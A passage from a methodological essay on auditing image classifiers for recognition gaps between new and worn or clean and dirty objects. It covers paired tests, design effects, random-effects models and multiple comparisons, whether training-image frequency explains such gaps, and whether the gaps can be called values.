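The classifier recognised 48 of the 60 shoes when they were new (80%) and 39 when they were worn (65%). McNemar's exact test uses only the 15 shoes whose result changed, 12 of which were recognised only when new. If wear made no difference, each of the 15 would be equally likely to change in either direction. The probability that 12 or more would be recognised only when new is then 576/32,768, or 0.018, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.035. If the same totals had come from 120 different shoes, Fisher's test would have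 given about 0.10.

Pairing helps because some shoes are easy to recognise in any condition and others are hard. These differences add noise to a comparison of two separate sets, but largely cancel out when each shoe is photographed both new and worn. In Miller's general formula, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two scores, so it gains nothing if a shoe's result when new is unrelated to its result when worn. At the rates in the table, 80% power would take about 85 shoes photographed twice, compared with 276 different shoes in two separate sets.

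For paired samples of 15 to 100, Arawjo recommends the mid-p test, a slightly less cautious version of McNemar's test that counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. Here it gives a p-value of 0.021. Arawjo also recommends Bonett and Price's interval, which adds one to each of the two counts of shoes whose results changed and then applies the textbook formula for paired data. The interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 27 points, so the effect of wear could be trivial or very large.

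The auditor still needs a control group like the unchipped mugs, in this case shoes that stay in their boxes between the two photographs.

### Ten photographs of one shoe

All these tests assume that the images, or the pairs, are independent. Auditors often break this assumption because it is much easier to take ten photographs of one shoe than to find ten different shoes. If the classifier misses a shoe from one angle because of its unusual sole, it will probably miss it from other angles too.

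Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of photographs per shoe and ρ is the correlation between results for the same shoe. With ten photographs of each of ten shoes and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 100 photographs are worth about 18 independent ones. More photographs of the same ten shoes hardly help, since even a thousand of each would be worth fewer than 20 independent ones. Two photographs of each of 50 shoes, also 100 in total, would be worth about 67. The mug protocol described earlier has 12 photographs per mug in each session, and at the same correlation those 12 are worth fewer than two independent photographs.

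In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect in tests of language models. One test, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school maths problems made by putting different names and numbers into templates. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much one model's score varied between draws. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, so two equally good models could easily score ten points apart. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

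The correlation within a template was about 0.74, but the typical correlation within a project was only about 0.04 in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. An auditor therefore can't borrow a value of ρ from another test. Qiu recommends a pilot with several items from each of at least 15 sources, which here would mean several photographs of each of at least 15 shoes that won't appear in the main test. The design effect also needs a correction if the auditor draws a large share of a small pool. On GSM-Symbolic, the simple formula predicted that concentrating on ten templates would make the standard deviation 2.8 times as large, but the true figure was 3.5 because the comparison sets already contained a large share of the available templates.

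The auditor can calculate clustered standard errors, which account for similar results within a group. Miller found that clustering made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. But the method has to estimate the variation between groups from the sample, and ten shoes are too few to estimate it well. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors were still too small when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave accurate intervals. A simple alternative is to average the results for each shoe and analyse the averages, which at least makes it obvious that the sample size is ten, not 100.

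### Shoes are a sample too

An ordinary classifier gives the same label every time it processes the same image file, so the gap for the 40 photographs of new and worn shoes is exactly 20 points. A flowchart in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluation statistics from the UK AI Security Institute, states that deterministic output needs no statistics, which is right for a claim about only those 40 photographs. But auditors usually want to make a claim about worn shoes in general, and then the choice of shoes is a source of uncertainty.

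*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives the two claims different names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of items, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the items that could have been in that set. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

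Psychologists have argued about this since at least the 1960s. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment by Edmund Coleman, which Herbert Clark took up in 1973. One experimenter tests people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds a significantly higher result for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significantly higher result for verbs. Both calculated correctly, but they treated the words they had picked as if those were the only nouns and verbs in the language. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Testing more people would not have helped, because the problem was the small number of words.

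Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) make the same argument about pictures in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*. In some of their examples, researchers test implicit attitudes by showing participants photographs of particular Black and white people, then draw conclusions about attitudes to the two groups. They point out that researchers seldom account for the sampling of the photographs. An image audit has the same structure, with a classifier in place of the participants. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, add that using too few stimuli can also make it unclear what the experiment measured. If all 20 worn shoes come from two brands, for instance, the test may be measuring the effect of brand rather than wear.

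The standard remedy is a regression with random effects. Suppose the auditor tests wear in several ImageNet classes, such as running shoes, backpacks and teddy bears, with several photographs of each object. If p is the probability that the classifier recognises a photograph, the model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × worn + (class effect) + (class effect of wear) × worn + (object effect).

The variable "worn" is 1 for worn objects and 0 for new ones, so b is the average effect of wear. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A drop from 80% to 60% lowers the odds from 4 to 1.5, which corresponds to b = −0.98. For a class that starts at 95%, the same b gives a drop to about 88%, so the same effect produces a smaller gap when the starting percentage is close to 100%.

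The bracketed terms are the random effects. The model treats each one as a draw from a bell curve, whose width it estimates from the data, rather than as a separate unknown. The class effect accounts for some classes being easier to recognise in any condition, and the object effect accounts for photographs of the same object having similar results. The class effect of wear allows wear to matter more for shoes than for teddy bears. In R, a common statistics program, the whole model is one line: `recognised ~ worn + (1 + worn | class) + (1 | object)`.

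The auditor can be far too confident if the statistical model doesn't let the effect of wear vary between classes. Suppose wear lowers recognition by 8 points on average across ten classes, but the drop varies between classes with a standard deviation of 12 points. Even with unlimited photographs of every class, the 95% interval for the average drop across all such classes would be about −1 to 17 points, because ten classes are a small sample. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises including terms for this kind of variation when the condition varies within a group, unless the software then fails to fit the model, which often happens with small samples. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version. They report that it remains stable with fewer than 20 data points per group because each group's estimate also uses data from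 the other groups.

Greene and colleagues fitted such a model, a regression with random effects for the photograph and the network, to photographs of homes. It explained 64% of the variation in top-1 results, compared with 43% without the random effects, so differences between individual photographs and networks mattered a good deal.

Regression can't make up for a badly chosen sample. The calculations treat the photographs as random draws from a population, but curated photographs rarely are. At best, the confidence interval describes what would happen if the same people collected more photographs by the same rules.

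### Testing many classes at once

Suppose an auditor runs one test at the 0.05 level in each of the 118 categories that Penman and colleagues identified, and the classifier has no gap in any of them. The auditor should still expect about six significant results (118 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, there would be about a 38% chance of seven or more, and at least one would be practically certain. An auditor who published only the significant results would be reporting only false positives.

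The seven values Penman and colleagues report may still be real findings, since large gaps would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But a reader of such a study needs to know how many comparisons the researchers made and how small the p-values were.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 118 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0004, and the sample needed to detect 80% against 60% rises from 82 to about 200 images per set, or some 47,000 for the whole audit. Arawjo considers Bonferroni's correction needlessly strict when comparisons share the same items, and recommends methods such as Romano and Wolf's, which account for the overlap between tests. Auditors who can tolerate some false alarms can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. This often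 makes sense for a first search through many classes, provided the auditor retests the promising ones with new photographs.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that a multilevel model needs no separate correction because it estimates all the effects together. The model moves an extreme gap in one class towards the average, and moves it further if the class has few images. This reduces false alarms, but it also shrinks the gap in a class that really is unusual.

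The number of tests can also grow without the auditor noticing. An auditor who tries top-1 and top-5 scoring with two lists of acceptable labels and five classifiers has 20 ways to find a gap between a single pair of image sets. Choosing the scoring rule and the classifier in advance avoids this.

### When the test finds no gap

The p-value of 0.30 does not show that the classifier treats new and worn shoes equally. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives an interval for the gap of −8 to 44 points, which is compatible with a slight advantage for worn shoes, no gap, or a gap twice as large as the one observed. Luettgau and colleagues likewise call a result above the threshold inconclusive.

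To show that two rates are practically equal, the auditor must decide in advance what gap would be negligible, for example 5 points in either direction. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out a larger gap. The classifier passes at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and 5 points. If it really recognises 80% of both kinds of shoe, the audit needs about 1,100 images per set for an 80% chance of a pass. Few curated sets are that large, so few audits could rule out a small bias.

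Researchers make the same mistake when they check whether two sets match. For example, they compare the brightness of the worn and new photographs, get a p-value above 0.05 and declare the sets equally bright. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (2016) is about this use of significance tests for "nuisance control". With 20 photographs per set, such a test would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which could easily affect recognition. It is better to report the size of the difference and include brightness in the regression.

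In very large sets, by contrast, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 20,000 images of each kind, a difference between 80% and 79% has a p-value of about 0.01, but few people would use a one-point gap to support a claim about how a classifier treats worn shoes.

### Five classifiers and one set of photographs

Auditors often run several classifiers on the same images. Classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same photographs, so if five classifiers all recognise fewer worn shoes than new ones, those results are not five independent replications.

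In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 13 variants of ResNet-18 that differed, for example, in design, training settings and the order of the training images. All 13 correctly labelled 48.2% of the ImageNet validation photographs (the trivial ones), and all 13 failed on 14.3% (the impossible ones). Their average accuracy was about 69%, so if their errors had been independent and every photograph equally difficult, all 13 would have been right on only about 0.8% of photographs and all 13 wrong on practically none.

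The agreement also extends to dissimilar models. The shares were similar for 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a network with feedback connections and CLIP, although that count allowed for one exception among the models.

In an audit, an unlucky choice of photographs therefore affects every classifier in the same direction. If the worn set contains three more impossible photographs than the new set, all five classifiers will show an extra gap of 15 points, whatever they have learned about wear. Meding and colleagues measured agreement with error consistency, which is 0 if two models share only as many errors as chance would produce and 1 if they make exactly the same ones. It was about 0.7 for the ResNet-18 variants. If one treats this value roughly as a correlation in the design effect formula, five classifiers' answers to one photograph carry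 about as much information as 1.3 independent answers.

Classifiers can still differ on photographs that are neither trivial nor impossible. When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible ones, agreement between many pairs of models fell almost to chance. Many photographs of worn shoes may well be of intermediate difficulty, so it is useful to publish each classifier's answer to each photograph as well as the five gaps.

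Running several classifiers is useful if the claim is about classifiers in general, in which case they should also be a varied sample. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* chose its models carefully, drawing one from each of 40 design families and spreading its choices evenly over the range of ImageNet accuracy. But 40 varied classifiers tested on the same 20 worn shoes still provide evidence about only those 20 shoes, so the auditor has to collect more shoes to replicate the finding about wear.

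## Do the training images explain which conditions are recognised?

If a classifier recognises new running shoes more often than worn ones, the simplest explanation is that it saw more new ones in training. If this is right, a model recognises objects in a given condition in proportion to how often its training photographs showed them in that condition. Testing this requires counting the new and worn objects in the training set for shoes, backpacks, mugs and other classes, then checking whether the recognition gap is largest where worn objects are rarest. One class is not enough, because worn shoes could be rare in the photographs and also hard to recognise for some unrelated reason.

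The counting is tedious because an ImageNet class has up to 1,300 training photographs, so checking 20 classes could mean looking at 26,000. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues annotated 12,000 training photographs as well as the validation set, but that is only about 12 per class, and they did not annotate wear.

A program can count images faster than people can. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) adapted CLIP to look for offensive or disturbing pictures, using photographs that people had rated as morally good or bad. It flagged about 40,000 ImageNet images, or roughly 3%. This is a deliberate overestimate, because the team wanted to catch every doubtful case and have people check them.

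A similar program could look for worn shoes, but it might miss the most worn ones, which other classifiers probably miss too. Its count of badly worn shoes and the recognition rate for them would then both be low, even if training frequency had no effect on recognition.

### How a condition becomes rare or common

Both steps in building ImageNet, the image search and the workers' vote on each label, probably favour typical views. Few people caption a photograph of a muddy sole "running shoe", and a worker who sees such a photograph may hesitate to vote for that label.

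Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested how much the workers' judgement mattered by rebuilding ImageNet without it. They selected images from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with accompanying text, using the text alone. The text had to contain a name of the class and be close in meaning to the class's definition. This gave them 822,000 images in 915 classes.

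Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet's own. The new images don't seem to be harder in general, because CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2 points between the two sets. However, CLIP may have an advantage on images chosen with its own text comparisons. The new images were more varied than ImageNet's, significantly so in almost two-thirds of the classes.

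Shirali and Hardt think ImageNet's pictures are so alike because people looked at each one before accepting it. ImageNetV2 offers some support, since its versions with photographs that people picked less often looked more like the LAION images. The researchers also searched LAION for text closely matching the original captions of ImageNet photographs. The images they found were still more varied than ImageNet's, so the captions alone can't explain the similarity. This is good evidence that the selection removed unusual views, though the study did not count worn or broken things.

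Workers also accepted pictures of the wrong thing. For *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022), 20 experts checked the 13,450 validation photographs in ImageNet's 269 classes of wild animals and found 12.3% of the labels wrong. ImageNet's own team had found far fewer errors, probably because telling similar species apart takes training.

The worst class was the black-footed ferret, an endangered animal that is active at night. Only 2 of its 50 photographs were correctly labelled, and almost all the others showed pet ferrets indoors. Anyone who counted photographs by label would have missed the error. Even a correctly labelled class can be lopsided. For example, 62% of the "jay" photographs show the blue jay, which lives in the United States.

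Selection can also make a grim condition common. For example, the "hog" class shows mostly free-range animals but also includes dead and dismembered pigs. Hagendorff and colleagues add that some kinds of crab and lobster appear almost exclusively in kitchens and restaurants.

These classes would be a good test of whether frequency in the training images explains recognition. If it does, a classifier should recognise a lobster more reliably on a plate than on the seabed, but a living hen more reliably than a dead one. If the classifier recognised living animals more reliably in every class, the result would need another explanation.

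### Does accuracy rise with frequency?

The best evidence for a link comes from models trained on images with captions. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections. For each concept, they searched the captions for the word, used an image-tagging model to search the images, and counted the examples that both searches found. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

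CLIP's accuracy rose with frequency, but not in proportion to it. Each tenfold increase in examples added roughly the same number of percentage points:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples).

Suppose b is 5 points and the same rule holds for conditions within a class. A training set with nine new shoes for every worn one would produce a gap of about 5 points, and a ratio of 99 to 1 would produce about 10. A large gap would need a very lopsided training set or a much larger b.

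Common concepts might also do well because the training set contains near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues looked at a model trained without the 50 million images, out of 200 million, that most resembled the test sets, and found that the relationship between frequency and performance remained.

But their concepts were mostly whole classes, such as "tench", and not conditions of one object. Classifiers also find some ImageNet classes much easier than others. Meding and colleagues found that 60% of the bird photographs were trivial for their models, compared with 20% of those in the group that covers implements and containers. The number of photographs per class can't explain this difference, because ImageNet's classes are all about the same size.

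Penman and colleagues found that performance doesn't simply follow subgroup proportions, which is closer to the question about worn shoes. This counts against strict proportionality, but the relationship could still be logarithmic, or strong in some classes and absent in others.

*Auditing ImageNet* (2019) cites Stock and Cisse's finding that the prototypical pictures of "basketball" included images of Black people, although the class is relatively balanced by race. Racial balance in a class therefore doesn't guarantee that a model treats each group as equally typical of it.

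### Why a count can fail to predict recognition

Some conditions hide the parts that identify an object, such as a mug's handle. More photographs of mugs without handles can help a classifier only if something else in them distinguishes the mugs from bowls. A condition can also make an object resemble another class. A running shoe without laces may look like a loafer, which has its own ImageNet class, so the photographs of loafers matter as well as those of worn running shoes.

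Other conditions are rare but easy to recognise, because they share features with common images. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example of bananas. People seldom write "yellow banana", because everyone expects the colour, but models trained on captions recognise the combination well. Yellow looks much the same on a banana as on anything else, so a model can learn it from other pictures. The same may sometimes be true of wear. Scuffed leather looks similar on a shoe and a bag, but a chipped mug looks little like a torn sock. The banana example also shows that counting conditions in captions is unreliable, because people leave out what seems obvious.

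*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) gives a mathematical model of this idea, in which a learner can pick up certain features from a single training example and then handle several of them in a combination it has never seen. The results of a small experiment were consistent with this. Networks learned to add three handwritten digits, a few of which were replaced by rare symbols, and those that had memorised the training data could handle two rare symbols together.

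Studies of real photographs disagree about how well models recognise new combinations of objects. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP models captions and had them find the matching pictures. Some test pictures combined objects that had never appeared together in the training data. CLIP put the right picture among its first ten choices about as often for these as for familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success, so one rare object was enough to make a combination hard.

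Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that combinations do matter. They measured how often two words share a caption, compared with what chance would produce:

PMI = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))].

Suppose one caption in 1,000 mentions a mug and one in 10,000 mentions a chip. By chance, one in 10 million would mention both. If one in a million actually does, the ratio is 10, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 2.3. A negative PMI means that the words appear together less often than they would by chance.

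Qu and Xie generated pictures that each showed an ImageNet object with a second thing. CLIP was 14 points less accurate on the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. When they pasted small pictures of other things onto real ImageNet photographs, the difference was 10 points.

The two results are probably compatible. Accepting any of ten answers can hide a moderate loss, so CLIP may cope with unfamiliar combinations and still be less reliable on them. A loss of 14 points would be enough to explain the invented gap for chipped mugs. But Wiedemer and colleagues studied only combinations of objects, whereas wear changes the object itself.

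### Retraining with the proportions changed

Comparing the number of training photographs of each condition with its recognition rate can't show that one causes the other. The decisive experiment is to train the same kind of model several times, changing only the share of photographs that show the condition, and test every version on the same pictures.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues did this with broader groups in *Representation Matters* (2021). In one experiment, a network had to decide whether the thing in a picture travels by air or by land. The team kept the training set at 10,000 images and varied the mix of animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). They described the error on each group g with the formula

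error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g is the number of training images from that group, n is the total number, and δ is the error that no amount of data removes. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. If wear made no difference to recognising shoes, σ would be zero and only the total number of shoes would matter.

For animals, τ was practically zero, so pictures of vehicles hardly helped. With p at 0.47, doubling the number of animal pictures cut the part of the error that depends on them by about 28%. For photographs of skin lesions, the same fit suggested that pictures of older patients improved results for people under 55, but not the reverse. The fitted constants were unstable, so these figures are more useful for describing the general pattern than for predicting a particular result.

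More training data sometimes makes a model worse. One source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 lesion photographs in the full training set, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. When Rolf and colleagues left that source out, the model became better at telling malignant from benign lesions in photographs from the other sources.

The most thorough test is *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025). It further trained existing models on 11 versions of a dataset, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while the total number of examples stayed the same. The data included chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this further training included any, but the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on photographs from one source if that training included none of them.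 Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on that group reliably predicted whether more examples would help.

The more differently the model represented the two groups, the more a group's share of the training data mattered. Before a network gives its answer, it turns each picture into a list of numbers. Alloula and colleagues compared these lists for pictures with the same correct answer, using total variation distance, which is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if their distributions don't overlap.

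For example, a network that sorted digits into odd and even could ignore whether they were red or green, so it could still handle a colour that was missing from the further training. But it had to tell the digits apart, so its accuracy on low digits dropped sharply when it was trained on few of them.

The team also proved that if the distance is at most ε, changing the proportions can change a group's accuracy by no more than 4ε plus the change in overall accuracy. At a distance of 0.02, that limit is 8 points plus the overall change. But the distance between high and low digits was 0.17, which gives a limit of 68 points plus the overall change, so the limit is useful only when the groups are very close. The measured correlation is more informative. An auditor could use it by comparing a classifier's representations of new and worn shoes before spending months collecting more images of worn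 ones.

Two recent methods for choosing training data add evidence from models that learn many classes. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) showed a model rare concepts more often. The model did better on rare ImageNet classes than a comparison model that had seen twice as many total examples, and it lost almost no accuracy on common ones. Some common classes still had low accuracy, so frequency was not the problem for them. *Mind the Tail* (2026) grouped concepts by whether its selection method gave them more support than random selection, less, or the same, then compared accuracy on the test images that showed each concept most strongly. It concludes that the concepts given more support shape what the model recognises, even though they remain rare.

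None of these experiments varied wear, dirt or whether the subject was alive. Núñez Jareño and colleagues came close when they trained networks on simulated pots, some of them broken. But they added intact and broken pots together, so their result can't separate the effect of damage in the training data from the effect of more pots.

For shoes, a team could train networks on 600 photographs per class, with worn objects in 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of them, and repeat this for about 20 classes and several random starting points. The new and worn objects would need similar backgrounds in the training photographs, or changing the share of worn objects would also change the backgrounds. The team should also train the networks from scratch if it can, because Alloula and colleagues found that a group's share of the training data mattered almost ten times as much when they did this as when they retrained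 only the last layer of an existing model.

If the gap shrinks steadily as the share of worn shoes rises, and disappears near 50%, the training photographs explain it. If the classifier still does much worse on worn shoes when they make up half of the photographs, wear probably hides something it needs. The answer could well differ between classes, with more photographs closing the gap for scuffed shoes but not for mugs without handles.

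## When does a recognition gap show a value?

An auditor might find that a classifier recognises 80% of clean household objects but only 62% of dirty ones, and trace the gap to a training set with hardly any dirty objects. People could agree on that cause and still disagree about how to describe the gap. One auditor might call the classifier squeamish, another might blame the people who collected the photographs, and an engineer might reply that the model generalises badly and that values are irrelevant.

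### The steps between a missed photograph and a value

Calling the classifier squeamish involves several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier missed more of the dirty mugs in these photographs | A scoring rule that people accept | It named something else that really is in the picture |
| Dirt caused the misses | Matched sets, or edits that change only the dirt | The dirty mugs stood in darker rooms |
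| The effect holds for dirty mugs in general | Many different mugs | A few odd mugs produced it |
| The effect holds for other classes | Classes chosen before anyone saw their results | It is peculiar to mugs |
| The labels take a side on an open social question | People who disagree about the question and would defend different labels | Everyone agrees on the right label |
| The effect matters in use | A particular application and its users | The application rarely receives photographs of dirty things |

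The pictures a model scores highest can suggest a cause but don't establish it. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* has a tool that returns the 15 highest-scoring ImageNet pictures for a class. If all 15 mugs are clean, dirt may lower the score. But clean mugs may also be better lit, so the agent still has to edit pictures to test whether dirt matters.

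Good photographs and statistics can show that dirt lowers recognition in many classes, but not that the labels match one side's values, because that depends on what people disagree about. A fastidious person and a slob agree that a dirty mug is a mug, just as the farmer and the animal-rights activist agree that the caged hen is a hen, so by a strict standard the failure to recognise the mug is just an error. By a looser standard, the classifier's behaviour only has to resemble one side's, and it does here because the classifier overlooks dirty things as a fastidious person might. The looser standard makes values much easier to find, and an auditor should state which one applies. To apply the strict standard, the auditor can show people from both sides the photographs with the classifier's labels and ask which labels they would defend.

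The claim about use doesn't depend on all the others. If a photo app can't find pictures of a poor family's stove, the family has the same problem whether the app fails because of the type of stove or because of the dim light, though the cause matters to whoever has to fix it.

### Values in what a classifier does

Penman and colleagues define values as actions, which is not how most people use the word. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), a project on AI and moral reasoning, gave its annotators a more ordinary definition, in which values are goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish, such as happiness or justice. A classifier doesn't pursue or cherish anything. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) likewise write in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* that prejudices and preferences belong only to humans.

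The best argument for the unusual definition is that things without minds often favour one answer to a social question. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, mention a kitchen counter set at standing height, which makes it inaccessible to someone in a wheelchair. They also describe a website that requires users to select "Male" or "Female" to create an account. The form builds in a position on gender even if the programmer never thought about it.

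An image label can likewise be insulting regardless of what the model believes. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) counts it as a potential harm when a model labels a photograph of a person "swine" or "prison".

This reading also provides a term for patterns that accuracy scores and studies of social bias tend not to capture. Penman and colleagues argue that classifiers take part in social processes in ways their creators did not foresee, so asking the creators what they intended would not reveal these patterns either.

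### Values of the people behind the photographs

On another view, only people have values, and the classifier passes on those of the people who took, captioned and selected its training photographs. *ImageNet Suffers from Dichotomous Data Difficulty* found similar decision boundaries in models of very different designs, which supports this view. So does a distinction that Steed and Caliskan (2020) draw in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*. The psychological version of their test for biased associations measures the associations of individual people, whereas their version measures the combined associations that a model learned from its training set.

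This view is useful in practice because it identifies people who can respond. Those who built a dataset can explain a decision, change their search terms or add photographs of dirty mugs.

The people who produce the dataset may not hold the value either. Sellers photograph clean mugs because clean mugs sell, and a worker may reject a picture of a dirty mug because the mug is hard to make out. Together they can produce a dataset without dirty mugs, even if none of them objects to dirty mugs.

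The training method also seems to make a difference. Sirotkin and colleagues compared 11 networks of the same design, all trained on ImageNet's photographs without the labels. They tested each for 39 associations, such as one between thin people and pleasant things. At a significance level of 0.01, a network trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated showed none, while networks trained to match altered copies of the same photograph showed between 8 and 12. If the associations came only from the photographs, the training task should not matter this much. The association test has problems of its own, though, so this evidence is only suggestive.

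### A failure that needs no values

An engineer can explain a recognition gap without mentioning values, for example by pointing to a network's reliance on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) describes tests with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another. The networks relied on texture much more than people did. A network trained on Open Images had a similar bias, so the problem is not specific to ImageNet.

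Mud hides the texture of a boot's leather but leaves its outline visible, so it removes the cue that a texture-reliant network uses most and keeps the one that people use. If this is the whole explanation, a clean boot in a leopard-print cover should be hard for the network to recognize too. Unlike calling the network "squeamish", this explanation predicts which photographs the network will get wrong and suggests a repair, such as training it to rely more on shape.

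But knowing the mechanism doesn't settle how the labels affect people. Steps keep wheelchair users out even if the builder left out a ramp only to save money. Someone could consistently hold that a network misses muddy boots because it relies on texture, that photographers' preference for clean boots made this worse, and that an app built on the network favours people whose boots stay clean. The dispute is then partly about whether to use the word "value" for effects, for people's attitudes, or not at all.

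A miss in one test doesn't show that the classifier is incapable of recognizing what it missed. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (what a system knows or can do) from performance (what it does under particular conditions). For example, someone who can't read a road sign in fog may be able to read it on a clear day. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. Christina Funke and colleagues found that one reported difference between human and machine object recognition disappeared when they made the test conditions more comparable.

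An auditor can check whether a network that fails to recognise muddy boots still extracts the information needed to do so. The auditor keeps the rest of the network as it is and trains only a new output layer on a few photographs of muddy boots. If the new layer recognises other muddy boots, the network had already extracted the information, and the original output layer failed to use it. That would count against the claim that the model has learned that boots are clean, but it would not affect a claim about enacted values, which concerns only the labels the classifier gives.

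### If every result shows a value

The hardest objection to Penman and colleagues' definition is that no result could count against it. If recognising dirty objects less often than clean ones shows squeamishness, then recognising both equally often shows another value, perhaps tolerance. Recognising dirty objects more often might show respect for things that people use. The classifier has a value concerning dirt whatever the auditor finds, so the test can't be evidence that it has one.

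A defender can reply that the claim is descriptive. An election poll is useful even though every party's supporters count as having a preference, because people want to know which party they prefer. Similarly, a charity that plans to sort donated shoes by machine would want to know how the classifier treats worn ones, and either answer would be useful. Penman and colleagues hope that attention to classifiers' values will help public debate, and it could do so even if those values are neither surprising nor bad.

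The reply is sound, but it makes "this classifier enacts some value" true by definition, so the only findings left are the direction and size of the gap. A count such as "at least seven values" is then informative only if some results would have counted as no value, for example any gap under 5 points. The reply also means that squeamishness can't explain the gap. If "squeamish" just means "recognises fewer dirty objects", then saying that the classifier misses dirty mugs because it is squeamish is circular, and we can't use the word to predict how the classifier will do on dirty tractors.

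### A prediction that can fail

The claim can be tested if squeamishness means a general tendency, which should also produce gaps in unrelated classes that weren't used to form the hypothesis. If the gap instead comes from a lost visual cue, it should appear only where the dirt hides something the classifier needs.

The auditor could start with 24 classes, from plates to tractors, and set half of them aside. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* split its 40 classifiers into two comparable halves by sorting them by accuracy, pairing neighbours and tossing a coin for each pair. The auditor can divide the classes the same way, sorting them by how often the classifier recognises the clean objects. The auditor then explores one half to form a hypothesis, publishes a prediction and tests it on the other 12 classes.

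For each of these 12 classes, the auditor measures two drops in recognition. One is the gap between clean and dirty objects. The other, h, is the drop when plain, clean patches cover the same parts of the clean objects. A straight line then relates them:

gap = a + b × h.

If dirt hurts recognition only by hiding cues, a should be about 0 and b about 1. If the classifier does worse on dirty things in general, a should be clearly above 0, because there will be a gap even where covering the same area doesn't hurt recognition.

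Twelve classes are enough to detect only a large general effect. Suppose h is spread evenly from 0 to 30 points and the gaps scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 6 points. The 95% interval for a then extends about 7 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of 14 would be good evidence of a general effect, but an estimate of 3 would be compatible with no effect or with one of 10 points. Noise in h also flattens the line and raises a, which biases the result towards the general explanation. Each class therefore needs plenty of photographs to reduce that noise.

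A general drop in recognition of dirty objects could have causes other than squeamishness. Dust dulls the colours of everything it covers, and dirty objects may be rare in the training photographs of every class. Human squeamishness is more selective, since mud on a dinner plate bothers people more than mud on a tractor. The auditor can ask people to rate how off-putting each dirty object is and add the ratings to the equation. If the ratings don't help to predict the gaps, "squeamish" is the wrong word, however general the effect is.

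The same approach would help explain the gaps that Hagendorff and colleagues found for hens and pigs. If the gaps reflect something about farmed animals, they should also appear for geese and rams. If the classifiers use meadows as a shortcut, they should also recognize lawn mowers less often on concrete than on grass, and views about living conditions couldn't explain that difference.

### Does the test measure what its name promises?

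Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. They call such a thing a construct, and construct validity is how well a measurement captures it. Jacobs and Wallach brought this framework to research on fairness in computing. They stress that validity is a matter of degree and that researchers have to support it with several kinds of evidence.

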